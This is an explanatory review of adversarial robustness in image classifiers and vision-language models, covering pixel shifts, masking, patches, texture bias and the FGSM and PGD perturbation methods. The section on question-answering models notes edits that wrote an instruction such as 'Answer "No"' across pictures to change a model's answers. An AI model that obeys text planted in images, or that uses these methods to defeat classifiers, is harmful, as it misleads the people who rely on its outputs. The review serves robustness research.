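| Filter responses | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
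| Keep every second value, without blurring | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Blur the original responses instead | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Keep every second value after blurring | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Set values below 5 to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 0 and 6 |

Without blurring, the eye disappears in one case and survives in the other. Blurring first spreads each response over its neighbours, so the totals match even after half the values are removed. But neural networks also have steps that set low values to zero, and in the last row one of these makes the totals differ again. The blurred rows and the last step come from Azulay and Weiss, who use them to show why blurring only partly helps. In one of their harder tests, a one-pixel shift still changed the answers of networks with built-in blurring about 15% of the time.

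The effect grows with depth. One network they studied, InceptionResNetV2, keeps only one position in 60 in each direction by its final layers, so an exact match is guaranteed only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in each direction, or one in every 3,600 possible shifts. The researchers also trained a small network that kept every position. It was perfectly stable under shifts on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as an ordinary network, but the method needs too much computation for large pictures.

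Some independent evidence comes from *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019), which found that classifiers were more robust to shifts of 4 or 8 pixels than to a shift of 1. Aliasing would produce this pattern if the networks discard values in steps of two, because shifts of 4 and 8 line up with the values that several layers keep. But a shift of 16 also lines up and did as much harm as a shift of 1, so aliasing can't be the whole explanation.

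Vision transformers have a similar weakness. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out that cutting a picture into patches is equivalent to applying a filter only at widely spaced positions, such as every sixteenth pixel. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch.

Azulay and Weiss measured how often a single one-pixel shift, chosen without searching, changed a classifier's answer. When they cropped pictures much as developers do in training, the answer changed for 5% to 14% of them, depending on the network and the software package it came from. When they shrank the pictures and placed them on a black background, it changed for up to 30%.

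Their results also help explain why failures cluster in certain pictures. ImageNet photos tend to have the subject in the centre, filling the frame. Pictures that closely resembled the training set almost never changed label under a one-pixel shift, while the least typical ones changed about 30% of the time. Training seems to make networks tolerate shifts only in familiar-looking pictures. A search is therefore most likely to succeed on an unusual picture, such as a dog photographed from far away among other objects.

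### Shifts that a camera could make

A shift of 24 pixels may push part of the object out of the frame, and it leaves a black strip unlike anything in an ordinary photograph. Either could fool a classifier even if it isn't sensitive to position. To test whether lost content was responsible, Engstrom and colleagues added a wide black border to each picture before moving it, so that nothing could fall outside the frame. They also trained classifiers on pictures with such borders. ImageNet accuracy then fell from 73.6% to 15.4% under the full grid, a larger drop than without the borders, so lost content can't be the main cause. The black borders themselves may also have had an effect, since classifiers trained with one kind of filling and tested with another lost considerable accuracy.

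*Lost in Translation* (2022) dealt with both problems. The study searched only for shifts and rotations that kept the whole object in view, using ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with the exact outline of each object. It zoomed where necessary and never filled gaps with black. Accuracy still dropped consistently across a large set of classifiers.

In *Lost in Translation*, a different paper with the same main title, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera. They scaled each picture to 256 pixels square, cut out a window 224 pixels square, and moved the window by a pixel or more, so that real scenery left on one side and entered on the other. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the object stayed inside every possible window.

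The models included OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2, another large general-purpose network. A third, AFC, was built to avoid aliasing and to give the same answer under wrap-around shifts, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite one. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which the output changed.

| Classifier | Label, random 1-pixel shift | Label, worst 1-pixel shift | Label, worst shift up to 9 pixels | Closest match, worst 1-pixel shift |
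|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 34.8 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.8 | 37.6 |
| AFC | 1.0 | 2.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

The last column shows how often a shift changed a picture's closest match. Shifman and Weiss used each network's internal description of a picture to find the most similar of 1,300 others in the same class. In this test, which produced their best-known figures, a one-pixel shift changed the closest match for about 40% of pictures with OpenCLIP and DINOv2, and for 11% with AFC according to their summary (10.2% in their detailed results). These figures matter for image search, but they are much higher than the rate at which a classifier changes its label. Two photographs of golden retrievers may be almost equally close to a third, so a tiny shift can change which one is closest without changing the label.

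The label-change rates are still high for an alteration that nobody would notice. Searching the eight neighbouring one-pixel shifts raised ResNet-50's rate from 5.5% to 13.6%. If the shifts had caused failures independently, the rate would have reached about 36%, so even one-pixel failures tend to fall on the same images.

### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss also proposed a remedy that requires no retraining. Their program scores every 140-pixel-square window inside the picture, using only the pixels in that window, and passes the highest-scoring one to the classifier. If the whole picture moves by one pixel, nearly all the windows remain and keep their scores, so the classifier usually receives the same window. The score needn't have anything to do with the object. Multiplying the pixels by a fixed set of random numbers works almost as well as using a filter that detects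 prominent blobs.

The program fails only if the winning window lies near the edge, where a shift can remove it or bring in a better one. A picture 224 pixels wide has m = 224 − 140 + 1 = 85 window positions in each direction. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that any shift of up to d pixels changes the answer is at most

1 − ((m − 2d) ÷ (m + 2d))²

This gives 9% for one pixel and 58% for nine pixels. The measured rates are much lower, because a classifier often gives the same label to two different windows. With the blob filter, DINOv2's label changed for 1.2% of pictures under the worst one-pixel shift and 10.6% under the worst shift of up to nine pixels. Its closest match changed for 4.9%, which is the basis for the paper's claim that it cut fooling below 5%.

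The paper reports an accuracy loss of about 1%, but DINOv2's accuracy on the test pictures fell from 84.1% to 82.4%, or to 82.7% with random scores. Other networks lost more. With the blob filter, accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points for ConvNeXt-L, a large network, and by 5.4 for its smaller version, probably because they are less accurate when given only part of the picture. Smaller windows make the guarantee stronger but give the classifier less of the picture to work with. The guarantee covers only whole-pixel shifts, not rotations, which did more damage than shifts in Engstrom and colleagues' tests.

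Michaeli and Soudry instead redesigned a network, the vision transformer XCiT-Small. The original's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.0% to 70.9% when they searched all 169 wrap-around shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction. Their version filters out fine detail before discarding values, and its accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%. It also withstood realistic shifts better than the other transformers they tested. But training it took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original on the same eight processors, which may explain why a developer would accept the weakness.

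### Newer models that answer questions

Vision-language models show the same pattern. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 560 pictures. It shifted each picture sideways in eight ways, by 4 to 16 pixels with wrap-around, and asked the same question each time. A single shift changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time on average, and at least one of the eight changed it for 19% of pictures. If the shifts had acted independently, that second figure would have been 49%. For Gemini, the single-shift rate was 7% and the rate for at least one of the eight was 17%. Both models are now old, so these rates may not hold for their successors.

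The same study reports that at least one of 27 edits changed GPT-4o's answer for 93% of pictures. That figure is weak evidence of how much shifts and rotations matter, because some of the edits wrote an instruction such as 'Answer "No"' across the picture, and those edits alone changed the answer for 92%.

Pictures whose answers changed tended to be ones on which the model had low confidence. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, stability under visual edits correlated strongly with confidence (0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Its accuracy was 88% on pictures whose answers never changed and 79% overall. Sideways shifts changed at least one answer for 31% of pictures when the model had to count objects and 14% when it had to describe the scene. Different models tended to fail on the same pictures, although the overlap was modest.

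Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found nearly the same rates in a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B. A shift changed the answer in 6.2% of trials, and the answer changed at least once for 16.8% of pictures. Average accuracy hardly moved because 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, but someone searching for failures can keep only the shifts that spoil a right answer.

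It is unclear whether larger models are more stable. Wani and colleagues found that they were more accurate but no more stable. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, however, sideways shifts changed at least one answer for 24% of pictures with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 17% with the 7-billion-parameter version. Shifman and Weiss also found the larger ConvNeXt more stable, with the worst one-pixel shift changing its label for 5.7% of pictures, compared with 10.2% for the smaller version.

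## How much of an image can be covered or scrambled before machines and people lose it?

Shifts and rotations keep nearly all of a picture. Covering or rearranging parts of it destroys information that people may need too, so fooling the classifier conflicts more directly with keeping the picture useful. How much a mask can cover before the image becomes unrecognizable depends on whether it falls at random, on the object, or on whatever the classifier relies on, which isn't always the object.

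### Covering squares of the picture

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues divided ImageNet pictures into a 14-by-14 grid and blacked out some of the squares. They compared ResNet-50 with several vision transformers, including DeiT-S, which is about the same size, and the larger DeiT-B. With half the squares blacked out at random, ResNet-50 labelled 0.1% of pictures correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 labels, while DeiT-S labelled 70% correctly. DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.7% on intact pictures to 75.5% with half the squares black and 37% with nine-tenths black. This implies that at least 8% and 55%, respectively, of its correct labels flipped to wrong ones.

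This slow decline suggests that most pictures contain several clues, any one of which is enough. Suppose the label survives as long as at least one of k particular squares stays visible. If a random mask covers a share f of all the squares, the chance that it covers all k is roughly

f^k

With k = 4, the formula gives 6% when half the squares are black and 66% when nine-tenths are, not far from DeiT-B's measured rates. Real pictures vary far more than this, but the formula shows why a random mask has to cover most of a picture before it often works. When Naseer and colleagues used bigger squares, in a 4 by 4 grid, the transformers lost much of their advantage over ResNet-50, probably because one large square can hide every clue at once.

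The researchers also covered the object or the background. To find the object, they measured how much attention a separate network, DINO, gave each part of the picture. One mask hid the squares that received the top half of the attention, and the other hid the rest. If half the attention falls on a tenth of the picture, which the researchers say can happen, the first mask hides a tenth of the picture and the second hides nine-tenths. The classifier DeiT-B still named 68.1% of the pictures correctly with one mask and 71.3% with the other, although the paper's caption contradicts itself about which is which.

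ResNet-50 probably failed more because of the black squares themselves than because of the missing information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of the same size and found that ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least important squares first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original label. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with half the squares missing kept its original predictions until much more of the picture was covered.

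Another test by Naseer and colleagues supports this explanation. They shrank each picture to 128 pixels square and placed it in a corner of a black background, which removed fine detail but covered nothing. DeiT-S averaged 62.9% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. The ResNet-50 result may be unusually low, since Maheshwari's ResNet-50 lost only 16.6 points when the picture shrank to half its height and width. The two studies may have filled the surrounding space differently.

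Black squares over the background are an easy way to fool a standard ResNet-50 without hiding the object. They work much less well on transformers. Jain and colleagues' comparison exaggerates the difference because they deleted squares from the transformer's input, which someone who can only upload a picture cannot do. But Naseer and colleagues painted the squares black for both kinds of network, and the transformers still did far better.

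### Which pixels are enough?

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels that will keep a classifier's output almost the same when the rest of the picture changes.

SEAMS first records the output for the intact picture, such as the probability of "ice cream". It gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1, and a budget limits the average weight. It then builds a mixed picture. Pixels with a weight of 1 come straight from the original, and the others come from two altered copies of it, one heavily blurred and one rotated, warped and recoloured. The classifier scores randomly cropped and tilted versions of this mixture. Gradients show how to adjust the weights and the budget to reduce

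average squared change in the output + 2 × budget

The first term penalises a changed answer, and the second penalises keeping many pixels. After up to 2,000 rounds, most weights are close to 0 or 1, and the pixels with weights near 1 are kept.

A small vision transformer gave one photograph of a sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". SEAMS kept about 1.6% of the picture for "ice cream", mainly from the white scoop, and 1.4% for "chocolate sauce", mainly from the brown drizzle.

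Masks this small work partly because the rest of the picture remains visible as a blur. Over ten test pictures, the average probability of the chosen label was 0.93 when the rest was blurred and 0.68 when it was plain grey. For a picture of a spaniel, the probability fell from 0.93 to 0.34.

A larger test kept 10% of the pixels and filled each gap with a slightly noisy blend of its neighbours. The average probability of the original label was 74% for one vision transformer and 76% for another, compared with 56% and 59% for the best rival method. But filling gaps this way can rebuild much of a picture from scattered pixels. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, over 100 pictures for two smaller networks, the transformer ViT-S/16 and the convolutional ConvNeXt-Tiny.

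| Pixels kept | ViT-S/16, 10% kept | ViT-S/16, 20% kept | ConvNeXt-Tiny, 10% kept | ConvNeXt-Tiny, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by SEAMS | 58.8 | 81.3 | 67.7 | 78.7 |
| Scattered at random | 51.6 | 66.1 | 43.9 | 61.7 |
| Solid block in the centre | 13.5 | 33.7 | 17.4 | 38.3 |

On ViT-S/16, scattered random pixels did nearly as well as SEAMS when a tenth of the picture remained, while a solid block in the centre did far worse. The share of a picture covered therefore predicts the effect poorly. ConvNeXt-Tiny still gave the original label an average probability of 44% when nine-tenths of the pixels were missing and the gaps were smoothly filled. In Naseer and colleagues' test, ResNet-50, also a convolutional network, got almost nothing right when black squares covered half the picture.

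Hiding the pixels that are enough to preserve a classifier's answer may not change that answer. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS may keep a single strawberry, and covering that one leaves all the others in view. Trędowicz and colleagues also tested removing the highest-ranked pixels first. On ViT-B/16, the probability of the original label, averaged over removals of 10% to 90% of the pixels, was 40% with SEAMS and 23% with each of the two best rival methods. Someone trying to defeat a classifier by masking would do better with a method that finds all the evidence, including redundant parts.

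Such a mask can also work on another classifier. The pixels that SEAMS chose for ConvNeXt-Tiny worked slightly better on ViT-S/16 (60.3%) than those chosen for ViT-S/16 itself, although the two selections shared only about 13% of their combined area. Selections from repeated runs on the same network shared about 60%. Images seem to contain enough redundant evidence for quite different selections to work.

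### The smallest crop that people can name

People can also recognise an object from a small part of a picture, but reducing that part slightly further can make the object unrecognisable to most of them. According to *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until more than half of their participants could no longer name the object. The share who named it fell by an average of 71 percentage points between the smallest crop that people recognised and a slightly reduced version that they did not. This drop is called the recognition gap.

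The gap for computer vision programs on the same crops was only 14 points. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the programs of the time lacked.

*Five points to check* disputes this because people's responses had determined the crops. Its experiment repeated the search with a neural network, BagNet-33, in place of the participants, keeping the best-scoring crop at each step until every smaller one fell below a probability of 0.5. The network's gap was then 99 points. In one example, its probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002. The human and machine figures aren't quite comparable, since one is a share of people and the other is a single network's probability, but both dropped abruptly.

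Srivastava and colleagues searched for crops on which a network's answer was fragile. On these crops the network had a moderately high gap and people had a low one, so a slight further cut changes the network's answer but makes little difference to people. People did poorly on these crops in general, though, so their low gap may mean only that they couldn't name the object even before the cut. The crops that were just sufficient for people were different from those that were just sufficient for networks, and neither set is a reliable source of pictures that fool a machine and remain clear to a viewer.

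### A small patch can do more than a large mask

An adversarial patch adds false evidence to an image rather than removing evidence as a mask does. The patch is a small area whose pixels an attacker calculates from the classifier's gradients, usually with no limit on how much each pixel may change. The attacker can print it as a sticker and put it on a real object, most of which stays visible.

*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence against patches that covered 1%, 2% or 3% of a picture. In a picture 224 pixels square, a 1% patch is about 22 pixels on a side. The classifier was a ResNet-50 that chose among ten kinds of object. The researchers counted only patched pictures that had already fooled the classifier, so their results show that patches this small can work but not how often.

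Trędowicz and colleagues tested calculated changes to 5% of each picture's pixels. The changes were faint, at most 8 steps out of 255, and the pixels did not have to form a block. They changed ViT-B/16's answer for 85% to 99% of the pictures, depending on which method picked the pixels. On DeiT-III-B/16, a similar network with different training, the range was 56% to 72%. Painting a random half of the picture black changed as few as 8% of the answers of DeiT-B, a network of about the same size.

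Mehrotra and colleagues' defence finds the two internal features that matter most for the classifier's answer and blurs the 5% of pixels that activate each one most strongly. It restored the right answer for 94% to 96% of the patched pictures. On unpatched pictures it preserved the classifier's answer 97.9% of the time, which again suggests that a classifier rarely depends on a single small area. The researchers did not test the defence against patches designed to get around it.

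### Texture against shape

Classifiers can still label a picture with much of it missing partly because small pieces are often enough to identify the label. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets to test how well small pieces work alone. A BagNet scores each small square of the picture separately for every label, averages the scores, and returns the label with the highest average, so the position of a square makes no difference. With squares 33 pixels wide, the right label was among the BagNet's top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With squares 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50, which can use the whole picture at once, reaches 92.9%.

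BagNets often recognised a tench, a large freshwater fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. Covering what people look at may therefore leave a classifier's evidence untouched. A likely example is the version of ImageNet, cited by Naseer and colleagues, in which Yang, Yau and colleagues obscured people's faces to protect their privacy. Blurring an angler's face leaves the fingers, the fish and the background alone, so there is little reason to expect the label "tench" to change.

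In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and networks classify objects by shape or texture when the two conflict. They used software to give a photographed object the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave that picture a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose among 16 kinds of object. The table shows how often people and networks chose the object that matched the shape, as a share of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

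| Who or what answered | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures | 81% |

These percentages exclude answers that matched neither object. Both people and networks gave many such answers, because the software had made many of the pictures hard to recognise. The last row shows that the preference for texture comes largely from the training pictures, since a network of the same design learned to use shape when texture was no longer informative.

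In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of some other object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape in five cases, the texture in four and neither in the other 31. A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), says the networks in this experiment classified by texture, but the counts only weakly support that. VGG-19 did rate the texture's label above the shape's for 17 of the 20 animals, but for only 6 of the 20 manufactured objects.

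Neither AlexNet nor VGG-19 gave the right label as its first choice for any of 20 glass figurines or 40 outline drawings. These pictures lacked natural texture and looked very different from the training photographs, but their shapes were still clear and people could name them all. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site", and "envelope" was its first or second choice for 14 of the outlines, perhaps because outline drawings are mostly white with thin black lines. The researchers collected the pictures from the internet rather than altering photographs that the networks had labelled correctly, so these figures are not flip rates.

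The network designs in the table, and the two that Baker and colleagues tested, date from 2012 to 2015. Naseer and colleagues found that vision transformers relied on shape more than convolutional networks of similar size. When they trained a vision transformer called DeiT-S only on repainted pictures, it classified by shape 93% of the time, close to the human figure, but it labelled only 52.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. A developer would therefore have to give up a lot of accuracy to get a classifier that uses shape as much as people do.

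### Does scrambling defeat people first?

If classifiers can work from small pieces and people need the overall shape, scrambling a picture may stop people from recognizing it before it stops the classifier. Baker and colleagues tested this by rearranging the parts of silhouettes, which destroyed each object's overall shape but kept many of its local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. The networks had classified all the original silhouettes correctly, so the experiment can show whether scrambling changes a correct label. But it covered only old networks and a small set of plain black shapes.

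Photographs give a similar result for one network, VGG-16. Brendel and Bethge scrambled them with a program that rebuilds each photograph as a texture, keeping its local features but moving them around. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.4%, which means a flip rate of at least 12%. Brendel and Bethge report that people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognize, but they give no figure.

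However, the program favours VGG-16 because it matches statistics of the responses inside a VGG network. This preserves the kind of information that VGG-16 uses, but the program isn't designed to preserve what people use. Brendel and Bethge add that the program doesn't work with ResNet or DenseNet designs, for reasons that researchers did not fully understand. They also found that deeper, more accurate networks combine information across larger distances than VGG-16 does, which should make them more sensitive to scrambling.

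Cutting a picture into squares and shuffling them is a fairer test, because the shuffling doesn't depend on any network. Naseer and colleagues found that DeiT transformers kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did. The transformers did best when the squares matched the 196 patches they divide a picture into, since every patch then stayed whole. A transformer with no information about the position of its patches also performed reasonably well. Training with *TransMix* (2021), a method for vision transformers, improved accuracy on shuffled pictures by 4.2%.

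Shuffling also creates straight edges wherever two unrelated squares meet. Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50 sometimes classified pictures as "jigsaw puzzle" when parts of them were covered, and the edges in a shuffled picture could cause similar errors. A convolutional network may therefore fail on shuffled squares because of these edges, even if it doesn't need the original arrangement. Naseer and colleagues did not show the shuffled pictures to people, so their results can't establish whether people or machines fail first.

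The inference holds for AlexNet and VGG, the networks for which there is some comparison with people. It is plausible for vision transformers when the pieces stay whole. Vision-language models may depend more on how the pieces are arranged, since the ones Saxena and colleagues tested lost 10 points on MMBench when the pictures were upside down. But turning a picture upside down also turns each small piece upside down, so that test doesn't isolate the effect of arrangement.

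Scrambling is therefore unlikely to help much if the goal is to fool a classifier and keep the picture recognisable. Baker and colleagues' opposite edit, which made small changes to the silhouettes' outlines but kept their overall shape, worked much better for this. The networks could no longer classify the silhouettes accurately, but people had no difficulty with them.

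## Why does a calculated alteration need so much less change than a random one?

Random noise usually has to be plainly visible to fool a classifier often. A calculated perturbation more than a hundred times smaller can fool the same classifier, because it moves every pixel in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out.

### Small changes that add up

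Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose no pixel value may change by more than ε. The score rises most if ε is added wherever the weight is positive and subtracted wherever it is negative. Every pixel then pushes the score the same way, and

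change in score = ε × sum of the absolute weights

With n pixel values and an average absolute weight of m, the score changes by ε × m × n. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

With random signs, some pixels raise the score and others lower it. The average change is zero, and its typical size (the root mean square) is

ε × √(sum of the squared weights)

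The table works this out for four pixels and an ε of 1 step.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | |
| Change, signs matched to the weights | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
| Effect on the score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Change, one random set of signs | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | |
| Effect on the score | 3 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

Over all sixteen possible sets of signs, the typical change is √18, or about 4.2, so matching the signs to those of the weights roughly doubles the effect. If all n weights have the same size, the advantage is a factor of exactly √n, which is 2 for four pixels and about 388 for the 150,528 values in a colour picture 224 pixels square.

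Suppose each of those 150,528 weights is 0.0001 or −0.0001 per step, and "cat" leads "fox" by 3 points. Changing every value by one step, with signs matched to the weights, shifts the gap between the scores by 15 points, so changing one value in five would be enough. One step with random signs typically shifts the gap by 0.04 points. The noise would have to reach 77 steps for its typical effect to equal the 3-point lead. Even then it would change the label only about 16% of the time, since it is as likely to widen the lead as to narrow it.

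Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when ε was a quarter of the brightness scale. A change that size would be huge in a photograph, but these digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them. Linear classifiers can therefore have the same weakness as deep neural networks.

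Training on random noise also gives little protection, because the random signs cancel out. One neural network misclassified 89.4% of calculated perturbations after ordinary training and 86.2% after training on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel.

### One step or many

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but its gradients play the same part for small changes. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the true label becomes less probable. It then takes one step:

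altered picture = picture + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that any pixel value pushed below 0 or above 255 is reset to that limit. Computing the gradient takes about as much computation as one training step on that picture. In one case, GoogLeNet mislabeled an ImageNet photograph after a change about as small as the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

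Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes FGSM as its one-step case. Each round has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient for the picture as it now stands.
2. Move every pixel value by a small amount, α, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Bring any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit.

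Repeating the calculation matters because the gradient changes as the picture does, so a single large step soon follows an outdated direction. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM, which takes only one step, caused error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet with budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels per pixel, so a budget sixteen times as large changed the error rate by at most six percentage points.

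This is also evidence that the linear argument is only approximate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more direct evidence. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and respond exactly linearly within each one. The study found that a picture and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and that the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. It concludes that these results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation.

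The finding rules out one fixed set of weights around each picture, but small effects can still add up across many regions if their gradients point in broadly similar directions. The success of a method as crude as FGSM suggests that they often do. A gradient-based method also has far more values to adjust here than in Engstrom and colleagues' search over shifts and rotations, so it matters little if one of the 150,528 pixel values stops helping.

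### From errors in noise to errors nearby

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula connecting the failures caused by calculated alterations with those caused by random ones. A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for every pixel value. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Suppose the boundary beyond which the classifier gives a wrong label is flat and lies at distance D from the picture.

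Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Most of the noise moves the picture parallel to the boundary, which has no effect on the label. Only the part that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The noise causes an error when that part exceeds D, which happens with probability

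μ = Φ(−D ÷ σ)

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

D = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

For a colour picture 224 pixels square with values from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1% put the boundary about 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, or 0.1 × 388 = 38.8, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture is. The noisy pictures have a PSNR of 20 dB, while the nearest wrongly labelled picture has a PSNR of about 64 dB.

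The earlier example gave a ratio of 388 because it used noise strong enough to fool the classifier 16% of the time. The next table keeps σ at 0.1 and varies the error rate.

| Error rate in noise (μ) | Distance to the nearest error | Noise length ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 303 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 126 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 82 |

Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with much stronger noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away. A distance of 5 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by a little over 3 steps out of 255.

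An attacker can get most of this advantage without controlling every direction. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that if the boundary is flat enough, a change in a single random direction has to be about √n times as long as the shortest one that works, while a change optimised within m randomly chosen directions has to be only √(n ÷ m) times as long. With 1% of the directions available, the change is 10 times the minimum length instead of 388 times.

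### What curved boundaries change

The formula applies to one picture that the classifier labels correctly, and μ is the error rate over many noisy copies of that picture. An average error rate over a whole dataset can't simply replace μ. The formula also assumes that the noise is independent and equally strong in every pixel value, and that the original label is still correct for the noisy copies. It measures distance as the total length of the change across the picture, which does not translate directly into a limit on the change to each pixel.

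The formula's most important assumption is that the boundary is flat. If the boundary were a sphere around the picture with a radius of about 39, noise with σ = 0.1 would also give an error rate of 1%, because the noise nearly always has a length close to 38.8. But the nearest error would be 39 away instead of 0.23. If the boundary had a narrow spike pointing at the picture, noise would rarely hit the spike, but its tip could be much closer than the formula predicts.

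Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if 1% of the noisy copies are misclassified, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Errors are farthest away when the boundary is flat. The inequality does not establish how close the clean picture is to an error.

Ford and colleagues therefore measured the distance from clean pictures as well. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of a picture's noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest misclassified image. For most pictures, the distance to that image was close to what they would expect if the boundary were flat. PGD can miss closer errors, so the true distances may be shorter.

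The prediction can be rough for a single picture, such as a photograph of a panda. With σ = 0.08, one noisy copy in a thousand was classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that label at a distance of 0.246, and a search aimed at it found an example at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, 38% of noisy copies would cross it. Ford and colleagues don't say how many did, so either noise often produced that label too or the boundary there is sharply curved.

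They also found a clear exception, an MNIST network trained to resist small perturbations. It resisted them better than an ordinary network but did worse in noise, with 78.2% accuracy at σ = 0.3 compared with the ordinary network's 96.9%. It appears to have learned to turn each pixel pure black or white, which makes its boundary far from flat.

### Accuracy at budgets of a few steps

A budget of 4/255 allows a change of length up to 6.1, about 26 times the distance in the worked example. An ordinary classifier should therefore rarely withstand a good search at that budget.

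The older FGSM results fit this expectation. A single step with a budget of 2/255 produced an error rate of about 63% or more on ImageNet, though that rate includes pictures the classifier would have mislabelled anyway. More recently, Trędowicz and colleagues fooled ViT-B/16 on most pictures with faint changes to only a few of the pixels.

Face classifiers did even worse in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A picture counts as safe only if all four fail. Two undefended networks correctly labelled 95.8% and 95.0% of unaltered faces, but at a budget of about 8/255, both fell to zero on the 1,024 faces tested. One of the four attacks, Square, uses only the classifier's scores, not its gradients. On its own, it left 0.2% of faces correctly labelled by one network and none by the other.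 With enough tries, a search guided by scores can do as much damage as one guided by gradients.

These results come from a larger budget and an easier task than ImageNet at 4/255, but together with the FGSM figures they make it likely that an undefended ImageNet classifier keeps almost none of its accuracy at 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists accuracies between 39% and 54% under AutoAttack at 4/255 for ImageNet classifiers trained to resist perturbations.

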